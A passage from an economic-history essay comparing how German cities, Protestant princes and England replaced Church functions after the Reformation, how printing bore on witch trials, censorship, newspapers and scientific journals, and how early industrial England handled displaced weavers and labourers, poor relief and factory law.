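The plague-based estimates are far larger. At the baseline estimate of 1.61 on the same scale, a city with an ordinance would be five times the size of a similar city without one. Dittmar and Meisenzahl suggest that the ordinary comparison may understate the effect because some rich and well-connected cities, most notably Cologne, resisted the change and prospered anyway. But the plague estimate is extremely uncertain, ranging from almost no effect to a city 25 times as large. It supports the view that the laws helped cities grow, but gives little indication of how much.

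The most useful comparison for judging whether breakdown alone led to improvement is among Protestant cities. The data include 87 cities in 14 Protestant principalities, 43 with an ordinance and 44 without. Cities with ordinances were about 45 per cent larger by 1800 than those without in the same principality. Across the full set of cities, turning Protestant had no detectable effect on size after accounting for ordinances. The fall of the Church's monopoly gave citizens a chance to change their institutions, but cities that turned Protestant without adopting an ordinance did not see the same growth.

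The evidence cannot separate the effect of the laws from the effect of the citizens who demanded them, so the laws may not deserve all the credit. Dittmar and Meisenzahl treat an ordinance as a sign of a wider political change, in which ordinary citizens had learned that they could force the city council to act. A city that copied the same law without that pressure might have left its common chest unaudited and its schools empty.

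### Princes and the monasteries

Outside the cities, the money mostly went to princes. They began seizing monasteries in the 1520s, and by 1600 the average number of monasteries near a town in Protestant territory had fallen by more than two thirds. Catholic rulers also took some property, but less.

Protestant theologians at first held that a ruler could have only what remained of this wealth after schools, poor relief and public welfare were provided for. The theologians who advised the Schmalkaldic League, a military alliance of Protestant princes, drafted an agreement that reserved the confiscated land for the new Protestant churches. According to Cantoni and colleagues, the rulers of Pomerania and Württemberg rejected the draft and the League never adopted it. The theologians could not easily insist because they needed the princes' protection.

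In 16 of the 18 Protestant territories in the study, the lords enriched themselves significantly. Count Enno II of East Frisia turned the monastery at Norden into a summer residence. The ruler of Hesse took 40 per cent of the monastic wealth, and by 1565 his yearly income from monastery lands was 25,000 guilders, a seventh of all state revenue. The duke of Württemberg drew 40,000 guilders from monastery lands, though the former monks there received pensions of 25 guilders a year, about as much as a skilled worker earned in 254 days.

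The rulers favored palaces and offices over schools and hospitals. In the second half of the sixteenth century, Protestant territories started about 1.5 more secular buildings per decade than Catholic ones, after allowing for earlier differences. This was a large increase on the pre-Reformation average of 2.2, and palaces and government offices made up about half of it. Cantoni and colleagues conclude that economic or cultural differences from before the Reformation do not explain the shift.

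The share of theology degrees at Protestant universities fell from around 10 per cent to under 2 per cent. Before the Reformation, about 57 per cent of graduates took a church job first, and at Protestant universities that likelihood fell by roughly 12 percentage points. More of their graduates seem to have become administrators, although the evidence for this is weaker.

The princes treated the collapse of the Church mainly as a windfall, but their subjects also benefited. If the ruler of Hesse took 40 per cent of the monastic wealth, then 60 per cent presumably went to churches, schools and the poor. In Electoral Saxony, where Luther lived, monastic property went into a common chest that supported orphans and paupers. A count of new buildings also leaves out any school that opened in an empty monastery.

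Princes and cities often belonged to the same territory. Dittmar and Meisenzahl find almost the same benefit from ordinances when they compare only cities that had the same ruler in 1500, so national character, doctrine and the quality of the prince cannot explain the whole difference. Unlike most princes, city governments had to live among the people who wanted schools and poor relief.

### England closes its monasteries

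The crown caused the breakdown in England. Henry VIII broke with the pope in 1534, Parliament approved closing the smaller monasteries in 1536, and the last of the larger ones surrendered in 1540. Henry wanted a divorce and money more than religious reform, and printing played a smaller part than in Germany, so England is a weaker example of a technological shock. The closures are still a very good example of what can happen when a government removes a provider of poor relief without replacing it.

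How much relief the poor lost is uncertain. Robert Aske, who led a northern rebellion against the closures in 1536, told his interrogators that the abbeys had given great alms to poor men, but he was defending his own cause. The historian Paul Slack's *The English Poor Law* cites an estimate that monasteries gave £6,500 a year in alms before 1537 and that private gifts did not make up this sum until after 1580. Any such figure is likely to be too low if it relies on the government's 1535 survey of Church income. The survey let monasteries deduct only the alms their founders had required, which left out informal gifts of food and lodging.

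In 1547 the crown also dissolved the chantries, endowments that paid priests to say masses for the dead. Some of those priests had taught school. The crown sold much of the monastic land, largely to pay for wars. Henry VIII spent some of the proceeds on new bishoprics and cathedral schools, and London recovered St Bartholomew's Hospital after petitioning for it, but England had nothing like a common chest.

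Parliament was slow to replace the lost poor relief. An act of 1536 asked parishes to collect voluntary alms, with little success. An act of 1547 allowed masters to enslave vagrants, but Parliament soon repealed it. No national law created a compulsory local tax for the poor until 1572. The act of 1598 required every parish to appoint overseers to collect the tax and distribute relief, and Parliament re-enacted the system in 1601. This system, known as the Elizabethan Poor Law, lasted until industrialization forced a harsh overhaul in 1834.

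The first compulsory national poor tax came 32 years after the last monastery closed, and the full system came after 58. As in Germany, some cities moved faster. London introduced a compulsory poor rate in 1547 and Norwich in 1549. The loss of the monasteries caused only some of the hardship of those decades. It removed part of the old relief system while the population was growing and food prices were rising much faster than wages. England would probably have needed a larger system even if the monasteries had stayed open.

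The argument that the dissolution of the monasteries brought long-run gains is based on the sale of their land. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, use the 1535 survey to measure how much monastic income came from each parish. By the nineteenth century, parishes that had supplied more of this income had more textile mills and a larger share of people working outside agriculture. They also had more gentry, more inventors with agricultural patents, and more *enclosure*, the conversion of shared land into private farms. The researchers' explanation is that monasteries had rarely sold land, and that the crown's sales transferred it to owners who ran it for profit.

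This is serious evidence that the monastery closures helped England to industrialise, unless the monks had settled in places with better prospects. It doesn't show that the poor were compensated. Enclosure often took away villagers' right to graze animals on common land, and mills that opened around 1800 came too late to help people who went hungry in the 1550s.

### The five questions

| | German cities with ordinances | Lands of Protestant princes | England |
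|---|---|---|---|
| Is the old job done? | Yes. Councils took over schools, poor relief and medical care. | In part. Some rulers paid for relief, but school and hospital building did not rise. | Poor relief, yes, in the end. Schools and hospitals recovered unevenly. |
| For how many people? | Residents of 103 of the 239 cities, apart from poor people whom investigators turned away. | Unknown, and it varied from ruler to ruler. | In law, the poor of every parish from 1598. |
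| Who can hold the successor to account? | Citizens, who could press the council, and auditors, who checked the chest. | Hardly anyone below the prince. | Local magistrates supervised the overseers. The poor had little say. |
| How long was the gap? | Up to 28 years for most adopting cities. | No clear end by 1600 in many territories. | 32 years to a compulsory national tax, 58 to the full system. |
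| What was lost during it? | Some years of schooling and relief, in a period that also brought religious war. | Much of the endowment that could have paid for schools and relief. | Monastic alms, some schools and hospitals, and much of the land that had supported them. |

Whether the German cities or England did better depends on the measure. The German cities were about a generation faster and gave ordinary citizens more influence, but their laws covered only city residents when most Germans lived in villages. England's system of poor relief eventually reached the countryside as well. A new tax had to fund it because the crown had already sold most of the land that used to pay for relief.

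## Witch trials, censorship and learned journals after the spread of printing

German cities took over the Church's schools and poor relief within a generation, but it took much longer to find a good replacement for the Church's role in deciding which writings people should trust. Printing weakened clergy and universities' control over religious and learned books, and churches and governments responded with censorship. Newspapers, copyright and scientific journals later took over parts of the Church's role, mostly after the worst of the witch trials and religious wars.

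### How the Church and universities controlled texts

Before printing, anyone who wanted a book had to copy it out or pay a scribe. For much of the Middle Ages most scribes were monks, so by choosing what to copy, the Church influenced which texts multiplied. From the thirteenth century, universities such as Paris and Bologna also supervised commercial copying. They inspected master copies of textbooks, which approved booksellers then rented out in sections. If theologians condemned a text, officials had a fair chance of finding and burning most of the copies.

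The system relied partly on violence. *Witch Trials* (Leeson and Russ, 2017) describes how the medieval Church sent a crusade and inquisitors against the Cathars and Waldensians, which it had declared heretical. In 1415 a Church council condemned the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus, who was burned at the stake. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) cites a historian's argument that his movement failed partly because it had no good way to spread its ideas.

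But the old authorities also held back some dangerous ideas. Belief in witches was common in medieval Europe, and in 1258 Pope Alexander IV issued a canon to prevent prosecutions for witchcraft.

A printer could produce hundreds of copies before any official had read one, and if one city banned a book, a press in the next could reprint it. In 1479 Pope Sixtus IV let the University of Cologne punish people who printed or sold heretical books, and in 1501 Pope Alexander VI told bishops in four German cities to stop forbidden printing. These orders had patchy results. When the emperor Charles V banned Luther's writings in 1521, most rulers in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose federation of German and neighbouring territories, did nothing to enforce the ban. That year is a reasonable date for the breakdown of censorship in Germany, because the authorities could no longer stop the spread of books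 they had condemned.

### The manual for witch-hunters

In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a friar and inquisitor, published *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"). He argued that witches belonged to a satanic conspiracy, and he told ordinary judges how to interrogate and convict them, using torture and hearsay that courts normally restricted. Local Church officials had obstructed Kramer's earlier witch-hunts, but print let him appeal directly to princes and their courts. He also reprinted a papal bull against witchcraft in the book, which lent it the Church's authority.

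Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000. Sociologists have tested whether Kramer's manual contributed, using records from 1400 to 1679 for 553 cities in Central Europe. They looked for the year of each city's first witch trial and tested whether a first trial was more likely when printers had issued more editions of the manual in the previous ten years, when nearby cities had recently held witch trials, and when the city had more trading links.

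All three made a first trial more likely. When the number of recent editions rose from its average of about 1.1 to about 2.8, the odds that a city would begin trying witches in a given year rose by about 30 per cent. Unusual weather in the growing season, which might have led hungry people to look for scapegoats, had no detectable effect. Cities that answered only to the emperor or governed themselves had almost six times the odds of starting trials that other cities had, while members of the Hanseatic League, a network of trading cities, had much lower odds.

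The result for printing is weaker than it looks. The count of recent editions in any given year is the same for every city, so the 30 per cent figure compares periods with many new editions to periods with few, and anything else that changed between those periods could explain the difference. Comparing cities by their distance from the printers is a better test, and the closer cities did not begin trials first. The researchers reply that books travel easily. This is true, but the evidence that cities copied their neighbours is still better than the evidence that magistrates acted on what they read.

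The data also do not include who bought the manual or how many copies each edition had, and they leave out villages and small towns. The analysis follows each city only to its first trial, so it cannot explain why some hunts killed two people and others hundreds. Printers may also have issued the book because they expected it to sell. Local demand is an unlikely explanation, since only five of the nine cities that printed it held any trials, but there may have been demand from readers elsewhere.

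Printers issued the manual repeatedly until 1520 and then not again until 1574. Prosecutions rose steeply from about 1555, so new editions cannot have set off that surge, although judges still consulted old copies.

### Competition between the churches

Leeson and Russ think that rivalry between Catholics and Protestants caused the witch trials. A church that was secure in a region could suppress its rivals, but where neither church could do that, each had to win people over. Prosecuting witches publicly advertised that a church could protect people from the Devil. In 1628, for example, Protestants in Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches because Catholic Würzburg and Bamberg were doing so.

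To test this, they collected records of 43,240 people tried in 21 countries and of 424 battles in Europe's wars of religion, using the battles to measure how fiercely the churches competed. Each extra battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8 per cent more people tried. The figure fell to about 3 per cent after they allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all of them. Battles in later decades did not predict earlier trials, which is consistent with the competition coming first.

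Battles are a crude measure of religious competition, however. Switzerland tried almost 9,800 people out of a population of about a million but had only four battles, while the Netherlands had 54 battles and tried 369 people. Leeson and Russ could fairly answer that the Swiss were deeply divided by religion without fighting much, but in that case counting battles misses the competition that matters most. The study of Central European cities also found that trials were more likely to start after decades with more battles, but less likely to start in places close to the fighting.

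The two explanations are compatible, because printing spread a theory of witchcraft and also helped to create the rival churches whose officials had reasons to act on it. But printing and a belief in witches were not enough to produce widespread trials and executions. Venice was one of Europe's largest printing centres, yet Italy had few trials for its size, and the Spanish Inquisition allowed barely two dozen executions for witchcraft. The willingness of courts to try and execute suspects therefore mattered at least as much as access to printed ideas about witches.

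Print also spread arguments against the trials. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit priest who had heard the confessions of condemned women, argued in an anonymous book that torture would make almost anyone confess. He published it without his order's permission. Stricter control of the press might have stopped his book as well as Kramer's.

### Printing and the wars of religion

Cowen counts the religious wars among the harms of printing. The worst was the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, in which an estimated 4.5 to 8 million people died, mostly from disease and hunger. The range is wide partly because many parish records were lost and because it is often hard to tell whether the people of an emptied village died or fled.

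The link to printing is clearest in the earliest conflicts. In 1525 printers produced about 25,000 copies of the Twelve Articles, a list of German peasants' demands, within about two months. The revolt spread across much of southern and central Germany, and the lords killed perhaps 100,000 people in putting it down. Even in this case, the peasants' complaints about serfdom, rents and dues predated the press.

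By 1618 the link was much less direct. The war began when Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled against their Catholic Habsburg king, a century after Luther's first protest. Catholic France later joined Protestant Sweden against the Habsburgs because French leaders feared Habsburg power more than heresy. Bohemia had also fought a long religious war from 1419 to 1434, before Gutenberg set up his press.

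Printing probably helped the Reformation spread too widely for the Church to crush, which left two armed camps across the continent. Rubin's finding that cities with an early press were more likely to become Protestant supports printing's role in that spread. But religious war in Central Europe clearly did not require printing, and the finding does not show how much more likely a divided Europe was to fight a war on this scale. Any figure for printing's share of the deaths would therefore be a guess.

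### The English Civil War

In England the political crisis came before the surge in printing. Charles I ruled without Parliament from 1629, raised disputed taxes, and provoked a Scottish revolt by imposing a new prayer book in 1637. He had to recall Parliament in 1640 to get money to fight the Scots.

Until 1641, the crown controlled printing together with the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. The guild helped enforce the rules, and in return its members kept their exclusive rights to print particular books. The Star Chamber, a royal court, punished offenders. Parliament abolished that court from August 1641, and the arrangement collapsed. Earle (2018) notes that historians generally explain the abolition as a reaction against Charles I's personal rule, which makes the cause political rather than technological.

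Printers took advantage of the end of press control. *The end of censorship* (Clegg, 2009) counts 2,177 items published in 1641, more than in any earlier year of English printing. The first of the new weekly newsbooks on proceedings in Parliament appeared that November, and competitors followed within weeks. War broke out the next summer. Pamphlets and newsbooks spread rumours and helped both sides recruit, so they probably made a compromise harder to reach. But they cannot have caused the quarrel that had ended press control.

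### The Catholic Index

The Catholic Church's main response to printing was the Index, a list of banned books and authors. The University of Paris issued the first formal one in 1544. Rome published its own in 1559, but printers and booksellers objected strongly, and a revised version with general rules for censors followed in 1564. The Church and its allies took 23 years from the failed ban of 1521 to produce a systematic list, and 43 to produce one that Catholic territories accepted fairly widely.

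Becker and colleagues tested whether the lists worked by comparing banned authors with other authors before and after each Index. Within 500 kilometres of Paris, the chance that a city would print a given banned author in a given decade had been about 2.3 per cent. After the Paris Index, that chance fell by about two thirds relative to authors who were not on the list. The lists generally worked better within the territory of the authority that issued them. Some of the Paris trade moved to cities like Lyon, where the theologians could not enforce their rules.

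Results elsewhere were weaker. In Spain the effect was tiny, probably because the Inquisition had already frightened printers away from such books. The Portuguese Index had no clear effect. After the Roman Index, fewer cities printed the banned authors, but the fall in editions was too uncertain to count as evidence.

The censors also suppressed many works that had nothing to do with heresy. More than half of the roughly 1,000 writings condemned in 1559 contained no passage against religion and were listed because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Censors also objected to editions of Aristotle and Cicero because a Protestant had written the preface.

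Venice largely left its printers alone until 1547, when it lost its Protestant allies and needed the pope's support. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano 2024) compares firms that had printed many soon-to-be-banned books with firms that had printed few. After 1559 the output of the more exposed firms fell by about 50 per cent relative to the others. A comparison with German and Swiss publishers suggests that half of this gap came from the less exposed Venetian firms printing more, so the city's total output fell by much less than 50 per cent. The largest fall was in literature in Italian and its dialects, not in religious works.

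Censorship's effect on scholars is harder to measure. The median published scholar at Italian universities and academies had 93 publications, counting later editions, in 1470–1539 and 27 in 1680–1749. In Britain and Ireland the median rose from 77 to 137 over the same period. But Italy also suffered wars and plagues and lost trade to the Atlantic ports, so *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) uses a mathematical model to separate the effect of censorship from that of economic decline.

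In their model, each generation of scholars takes ideas from the books it inherits. Banning a book therefore deprives later scholars of its ideas and pushes talented people towards safer subjects. They estimate that the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher without censorship, but only 12 per cent higher if incomes had not fallen. A logarithm compresses large numbers, so this does not mean 43 per cent more books. The estimate also depends on how well the model describes scholars' learning. Still, it agrees with the Venetian evidence that censorship changed what people wrote as well as what they could buy.

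### Newspapers and copyright in England

Parliament intended to control the English press. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, in July 1641 it was already ordering the Stationers to record the names of people who brought them material to print. In June 1643 it restored licensing, which required an official to approve a work before it was printed. Parliament complained in the ordinance of "false, forged, scandalous, seditious, libellous, and unlicensed" papers (*An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*, British History Online).

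The gap between the two licensing systems therefore lasted only two years, but the new system was little better than the old one. The poet John Milton and other critics thought it scarcely different from the king's rules of 1637, and the historian Mendle judges it only partly successful. Oliver Cromwell later clamped down on newsbooks in 1655, and Parliament passed a new licensing act in 1662, after the monarchy returned.

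England's Licensing Act lapsed in 1695, when Parliament did not renew it. Members of the House of Commons complained mainly about the Stationers' monopoly and about officials searching people's houses, and said little about a right to free speech. They did not design a replacement. Printers set up in provincial towns, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. Governments no longer reviewed texts before publication, but they could still prosecute writers for sedition, and from 1712 they taxed newspapers.

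The same lapse led to copyright. The Stationers had lost the legal backing for their exclusive rights and repeatedly asked Parliament to bring licensing back. When that failed, they argued that authors needed protection. The Copyright Act, in force from April 1710, gave the author of a new book the sole right to print it for 14 years, and for another 14 if the author was still alive at the end of that term. Authors usually sold this right to a bookseller.

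Parliament wrote the act deliberately, but it took 15 years to arrive and replaced only the commercial half of the old system. The act settled who could print a book, while readers had to decide for themselves whether to believe it.

### The Royal Society and its journal

A small group of natural philosophers in London founded the Royal Society in 1660 to check claims. They met to watch experiments and discuss the results, and their motto meant roughly "take nobody's word for it".

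The Society's journal, *Philosophical Transactions*, was less planned. Henry Oldenburg, the secretary, started it in March 1665 as a private venture, drawing on his large correspondence and hoping to make some money. The Society took formal responsibility for it only in 1752, when it set up a committee to choose the papers. Written reports from expert referees, now a standard part of scientific publishing, became regular only in the 1830s, more than 160 years after the journal began.

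The Society did little to end the witch trials, since prosecutions fell steeply around 1650, a decade before it was founded. Leeson and Russ link that fall to the Peace of Westphalia, the 1648 settlement that fixed the religion of each territory in the Holy Roman Empire and so gave the churches less reason to compete. They suggest that science may later have weakened popular belief in witches, which would help explain why the remaining trials died out by about 1700. But better methods for testing claims did not immediately lead to better conclusions, even within the Society. Joseph Glanvill, an early fellow, collected eyewitness testimony to argue that witches were real.

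### The five questions

| | Catholic Index | English press after licensing | Royal Society and its journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the old job done? | In part. Censors reduced the printing of many banned authors but also suppressed harmless and useful work. | In part. Readers could compare rival accounts, but nobody had to check them before printing. | Yes, for some scientific claims. Religion and politics were outside its scope. |
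| For how many people? | Readers in Catholic territories that enforced it. | People who could read a newspaper or hear one read aloud, at first mostly in towns. | A few hundred fellows, and a wider circle of readers and correspondents. |
| Who can hold the successor to account? | Church and state officials. Authors and readers had little say. | Buyers, rival publishers and the courts. | Fellows, and anyone with the means to repeat an experiment. |
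| How long was the gap? | 23 years from the failed ban of 1521 to the Paris Index, 43 to the revised Roman one. | 2 years from 1641 to restored licensing, 54 to its final lapse, 69 to the Copyright Act. | 144 years from 1521 to the journal, or 24 from the English collapse of 1641. |
| What was lost during it? | Lives in the early religious wars, only partly because of printing. | Lives in a civil war that print may have worsened but did not start. | Most of the roughly 45,000 people executed for witchcraft, an unknown share of them because of printing. |

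## Work rules and poor relief in industrial England

The Elizabethan Poor Law, which England created after the monasteries closed, was still in force when the first cotton mills opened. So was the Statute of Artificers of 1563, which regulated jobs and wages. Between 1799 and 1834 Parliament banned trade unions, repealed the main parts of the statute and made poor relief much harsher. The first real replacement, factory inspection, came in 1833. Unions did not gain secure legal rights until the 1870s, and national insurance did not arrive until 1911.

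### The old protections

Under the Statute of Artificers, anyone who wanted to practise a craft had to serve a seven-year apprenticeship, and local magistrates set maximum wages every year. An act of 1604 also let magistrates set minimum pay for cloth workers. The apprenticeship rule kept wages up within a trade by limiting who could enter it.

Most spinning and weaving took place at home. A weaver's children wound the thread, his wife took turns at the loom, and the family decided when to work. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, warn against idealizing this life, but note that people spoke of weavers as selling their cloth, not their labour. If work ran out, the parish had to help. From 1795 many southern parishes also topped up low wages according to bread prices and family size.

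Some of these protections had weakened before the machines arrived. By the middle of the eighteenth century, magistrates in most places had stopped setting wages, and the courts had ruled that the apprenticeship clauses covered only trades that existed in 1563, which excluded most of the cotton industry.

### How the machines undermined them

Spinning changed first. Early in the eighteenth century it took over 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut that to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. Women who had spun at home lost the work, but plentiful, cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers. Many former spinners took up weaving, and protests against the spinning machines soon died down.

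The boom also left weavers exposed, because plain weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and no apprenticeship law limited the number of cotton weavers. When pay began to fall after 1800, weavers asked the government for a legal minimum wage. According to an older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, a witness told Parliament in 1808 that the leading manufacturers of Bolton generally wanted one too, presumably because it would stop rivals from undercutting them. Parliament refused. In 1812 weavers around Glasgow persuaded magistrates to set a list of wages under Scottish law, but employers ignored it, and the authorities jailed the leaders of the strike that followed.

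Parliament then repealed the parts of the Statute of Artificers that workers were trying to revive, the wage clauses in 1813 and the apprenticeship clauses in 1814. By the usual count, about 300,000 people, few of whom could vote, had signed petitions to keep apprenticeship, and about 2,000 had signed for repeal.

Workers could not legally bargain together either. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 let magistrates jail people for joining together to raise wages or shorten hours. The 1800 act also forbade employers to combine, but Acemoglu and Johnson report that the government never enforced this ban and that factory owners agreed not to hire workers who had quit a neighbour's mill.

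Some workers turned to breaking machines. The Luddites, who were most active from 1811 to 1813, included Nottinghamshire stocking-knitters who smashed frames on which employers used unapprenticed labour to make shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, the skilled men who finished woollen cloth attacked the machines that were replacing them, after trying for years to get old laws against such machines enforced. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and 17 men convicted at York were hanged in January 1813.

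### The handloom weavers

No large group of workers lost more than the handloom weavers. The German economist Schulze-Gaevernitz, in *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent*, reproduces figures from a parliamentary inquiry for weavers of a better-paid cloth in Bolton:

| Years | Average weekly pay | Wheat flour it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1797–1804 | 26s 8d | 100 lb |
| 1804–1811 | 20s 0d | 79 lb |
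| 1811–1818 | 14s 7d | 60 lb |
| 1818–1825 | 8s 9d | 48 lb |
| 1825–1832 | 6s 4d | 38 lb |

Money pay fell by 76 per cent, and the flour it could buy by 62 per cent. Estimates for the whole cotton industry show a similar fall. Acemoglu and Johnson cite handloom weavers' average weekly pay as 240 pence in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Weavers were probably working longer hours by then, so their hourly pay fell further. A weaver from Bury complained in an 1818 letter, reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers*, that shopkeepers and tailors no longer gave weavers credit.

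Acemoglu and Johnson blame mainly the power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but much of the fall came before power looms were common. Weavers' pay in Bolton had already dropped by almost half by 1811–1818, and in 1813 Britain had only about 2,400 power looms against more than 200,000 handloom weavers. Schulze-Gaevernitz points to exports of English yarn, which let weavers on the Continent, where food was cheaper, compete with English ones. Crowding surely mattered too, since the number of handloom weavers rose from 164,000 in 1801 to 240,000 in 1820. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered. There were 14,150 power looms in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833, and by the mid-1820s a boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver.

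Handloom weavers found it difficult to leave their trade. In 1820 factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, and they preferred women and children, who were cheaper. Some weavers also hated the idea of factory discipline. The few who already worked handlooms in sheds beside the mills did better, and *The Industrial Revolution* suggests that the mills took most of them on as power looms came in. There were still 188,000 handloom weavers in 1835 and 40,000 in 1850, but only 3,000 by 1862.

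The weavers' decline may have changed the economist David Ricardo's mind. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying that it could.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

In the countryside, the most important machine was the thresher, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had supplied up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. From the summer of 1830 labourers rioted more than 3,000 times, burning barns, breaking threshers and sending threats signed with the invented name "Captain Swing". They also drove out overseers of the poor (Conversable Economist, *The Captain Swing Riots*, 2019). The army put down the revolt, and courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted.

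In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They located the machines using newspaper advertisements and farm surveys, then matched them with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded threshing machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one.

Farmers may have avoided buying threshers where they feared unrest, which would hide part of the machines' effect on riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil as a natural experiment. Early threshers were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers seldom grew on heavy clay. Parishes with the heaviest soils had about half as many threshers as those with the lightest, and far fewer riots. Before 1830, heavy-soil and light-soil parishes had similar levels of unrest and similar shares of people working on farms.

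This is good evidence that threshing machines helped cause the riots, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The simple comparison implies about 0.4 extra riots per machine, while the soil method implies more than six. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the difference to missing records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them.

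The link between threshing machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. An earlier draft of *Rage Against the Machines* also reported that farmers in riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades, but the published article does not include this claim. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare for displaced workers makes such unrest less likely. That is plausible, but the rioters already had a welfare system, and the study lacked the data to test whether discontent with it helped cause the riots.

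### The Poor Law of 1834

The government appointed a commission on poor relief in 1832, soon after the riots. Its leading members, the economist Nassau Senior and the reformer Edwin Chadwick, believed that wage top-ups encouraged idleness and let farmers pay too little. The 1834 act grouped parishes into larger districts under elected guardians and a central commission. Able-bodied people were supposed to get help only inside a workhouse, where conditions had to be worse than those of the poorest independent labourer. Workhouses separated husbands from wives and parents from children.

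Ratepayers, who paid the local tax for relief, were the main winners. Spending fell by roughly a third within three years, partly because of good harvests. In northern factory towns, where a slump could put thousands out of work in a week, crowds and some local officials resisted the new system. Most paupers in England continued to receive relief at home. In 1845 a scandal broke over the workhouse at Andover, where hungry inmates had gnawed the bones they were supposed to crush for fertilizer.

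Reformers had promised that harsher relief would make labourers work harder and move to where employers needed them. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, agrees that the old system had kept men in the countryside. But Clark and Page (2019), in *Welfare Reform, 1834*, compared parishes that had spent different amounts on relief and found no sign that the cuts brought economic gains. If they are right, the poor lost a great deal and the country gained little except lower taxes.

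### The Engels' pause

Weavers and threshers were a minority, but Allen finds that most workers gained little for decades. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent, while the average real wage, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12 per cent. Real wages did not grow from 1800 to 1830. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

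Allen explains the pause with a mathematical model of the economy. New inventions made investment more profitable, and the return on capital rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for new mills, machines and housing had to come from profits and rents. Capital and labour are also poor substitutes in the model, with an *elasticity of substitution* of about 0.2. If labour becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to capital, employers use only about 2 per cent more capital per worker. Better technology therefore did little to raise wages until investment caught up with it, around the middle of the century.

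Allen's model leaves out later institutions such as unions and factory laws, yet wages in it start to recover at about the right time. Acemoglu and Johnson give part of the credit for the recovery to unions and wider voting rights, along with technologies that created new kinds of work. A model that fits the past does not rule out other causes, but the dates favour Allen's account of how the recovery started. Real wages grew by 0.86 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, before unions had much legal security.

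*Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) challenges the idea that there was a pause. Crafts recalculates Allen's 46 per cent as 39 per cent. More importantly, he points out that the cost of living is the wrong measure for judging how workers and owners divided the national income. Britain produced huge amounts of cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper, while workers spent most of their pay on things like bread and rent. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages roughly kept pace with output. By this measure, labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, and profits' share grew at the expense of landlords. Crafts concludes that the main problem was slow growth.

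Crafts still accepts that living standards lagged behind output. How far they lagged depends on whose wages and prices one uses:

| Source of estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12 per cent |
| Allen's price index with Feinstein's wages | 18 per cent |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35 per cent |
| Clark | 46.5 per cent |

In *Unreal wages?* (2018), Humphries and Weisdorf use the pay of workers hired by the year to argue that older estimates, based on daily wages, understate incomes in this period. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher figures. Feinstein also allowed for unemployment, family size and the costs of city life, and found that the average working-class family's living standard rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s, according to the abstract in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

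Population growth, as well as machines, put pressure on wages. Crafts and Mills (2023) estimate in *Considering the counterfactual* that England's population could grow by only about 0.4 per cent a year before 1760 without pushing wages down, and by 1.5 per cent afterwards. They calculate that the population surge of the early industrial decades would have been catastrophic for wages if it had come before industrialization. The average worker was therefore probably better off than without industrialization, but this comparison doesn't show whether the same machines with better rules would have done more for workers.

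The argument has returned in debates about AI. Atkinson (2025), in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, calls the story of a fifty-year wait "at best contested and, at worst, wrong". Historians do contest it, but their dispute is about averages, and handloom weavers' pay collapsed whichever price index one uses.

### Factory inspectors and the ten-hour day

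Parliament had limited children's hours in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819, but it appointed nobody full-time to check. The act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited those under 13 to nine hours a day, and created four inspectors for the whole country. Committees of mill workers had pressed for a ten-hour day, with help from Tory reformers such as Lord Ashley and a few manufacturers. Most mill owners opposed the campaign. In 1837 Senior argued that all of a mill's profit came from the last hour of the working day, so a ten-hour limit would ruin the industry.

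The Ten Hours Act of 1847 covered women and teenagers in textile mills. It also shortened many men's hours, because men could seldom run a mill without them. Some employers got around the act by working people in relays, until an act of 1850 set the times of day when women and teenagers could work. In return, the new act allowed them to work ten and a half hours on weekdays.

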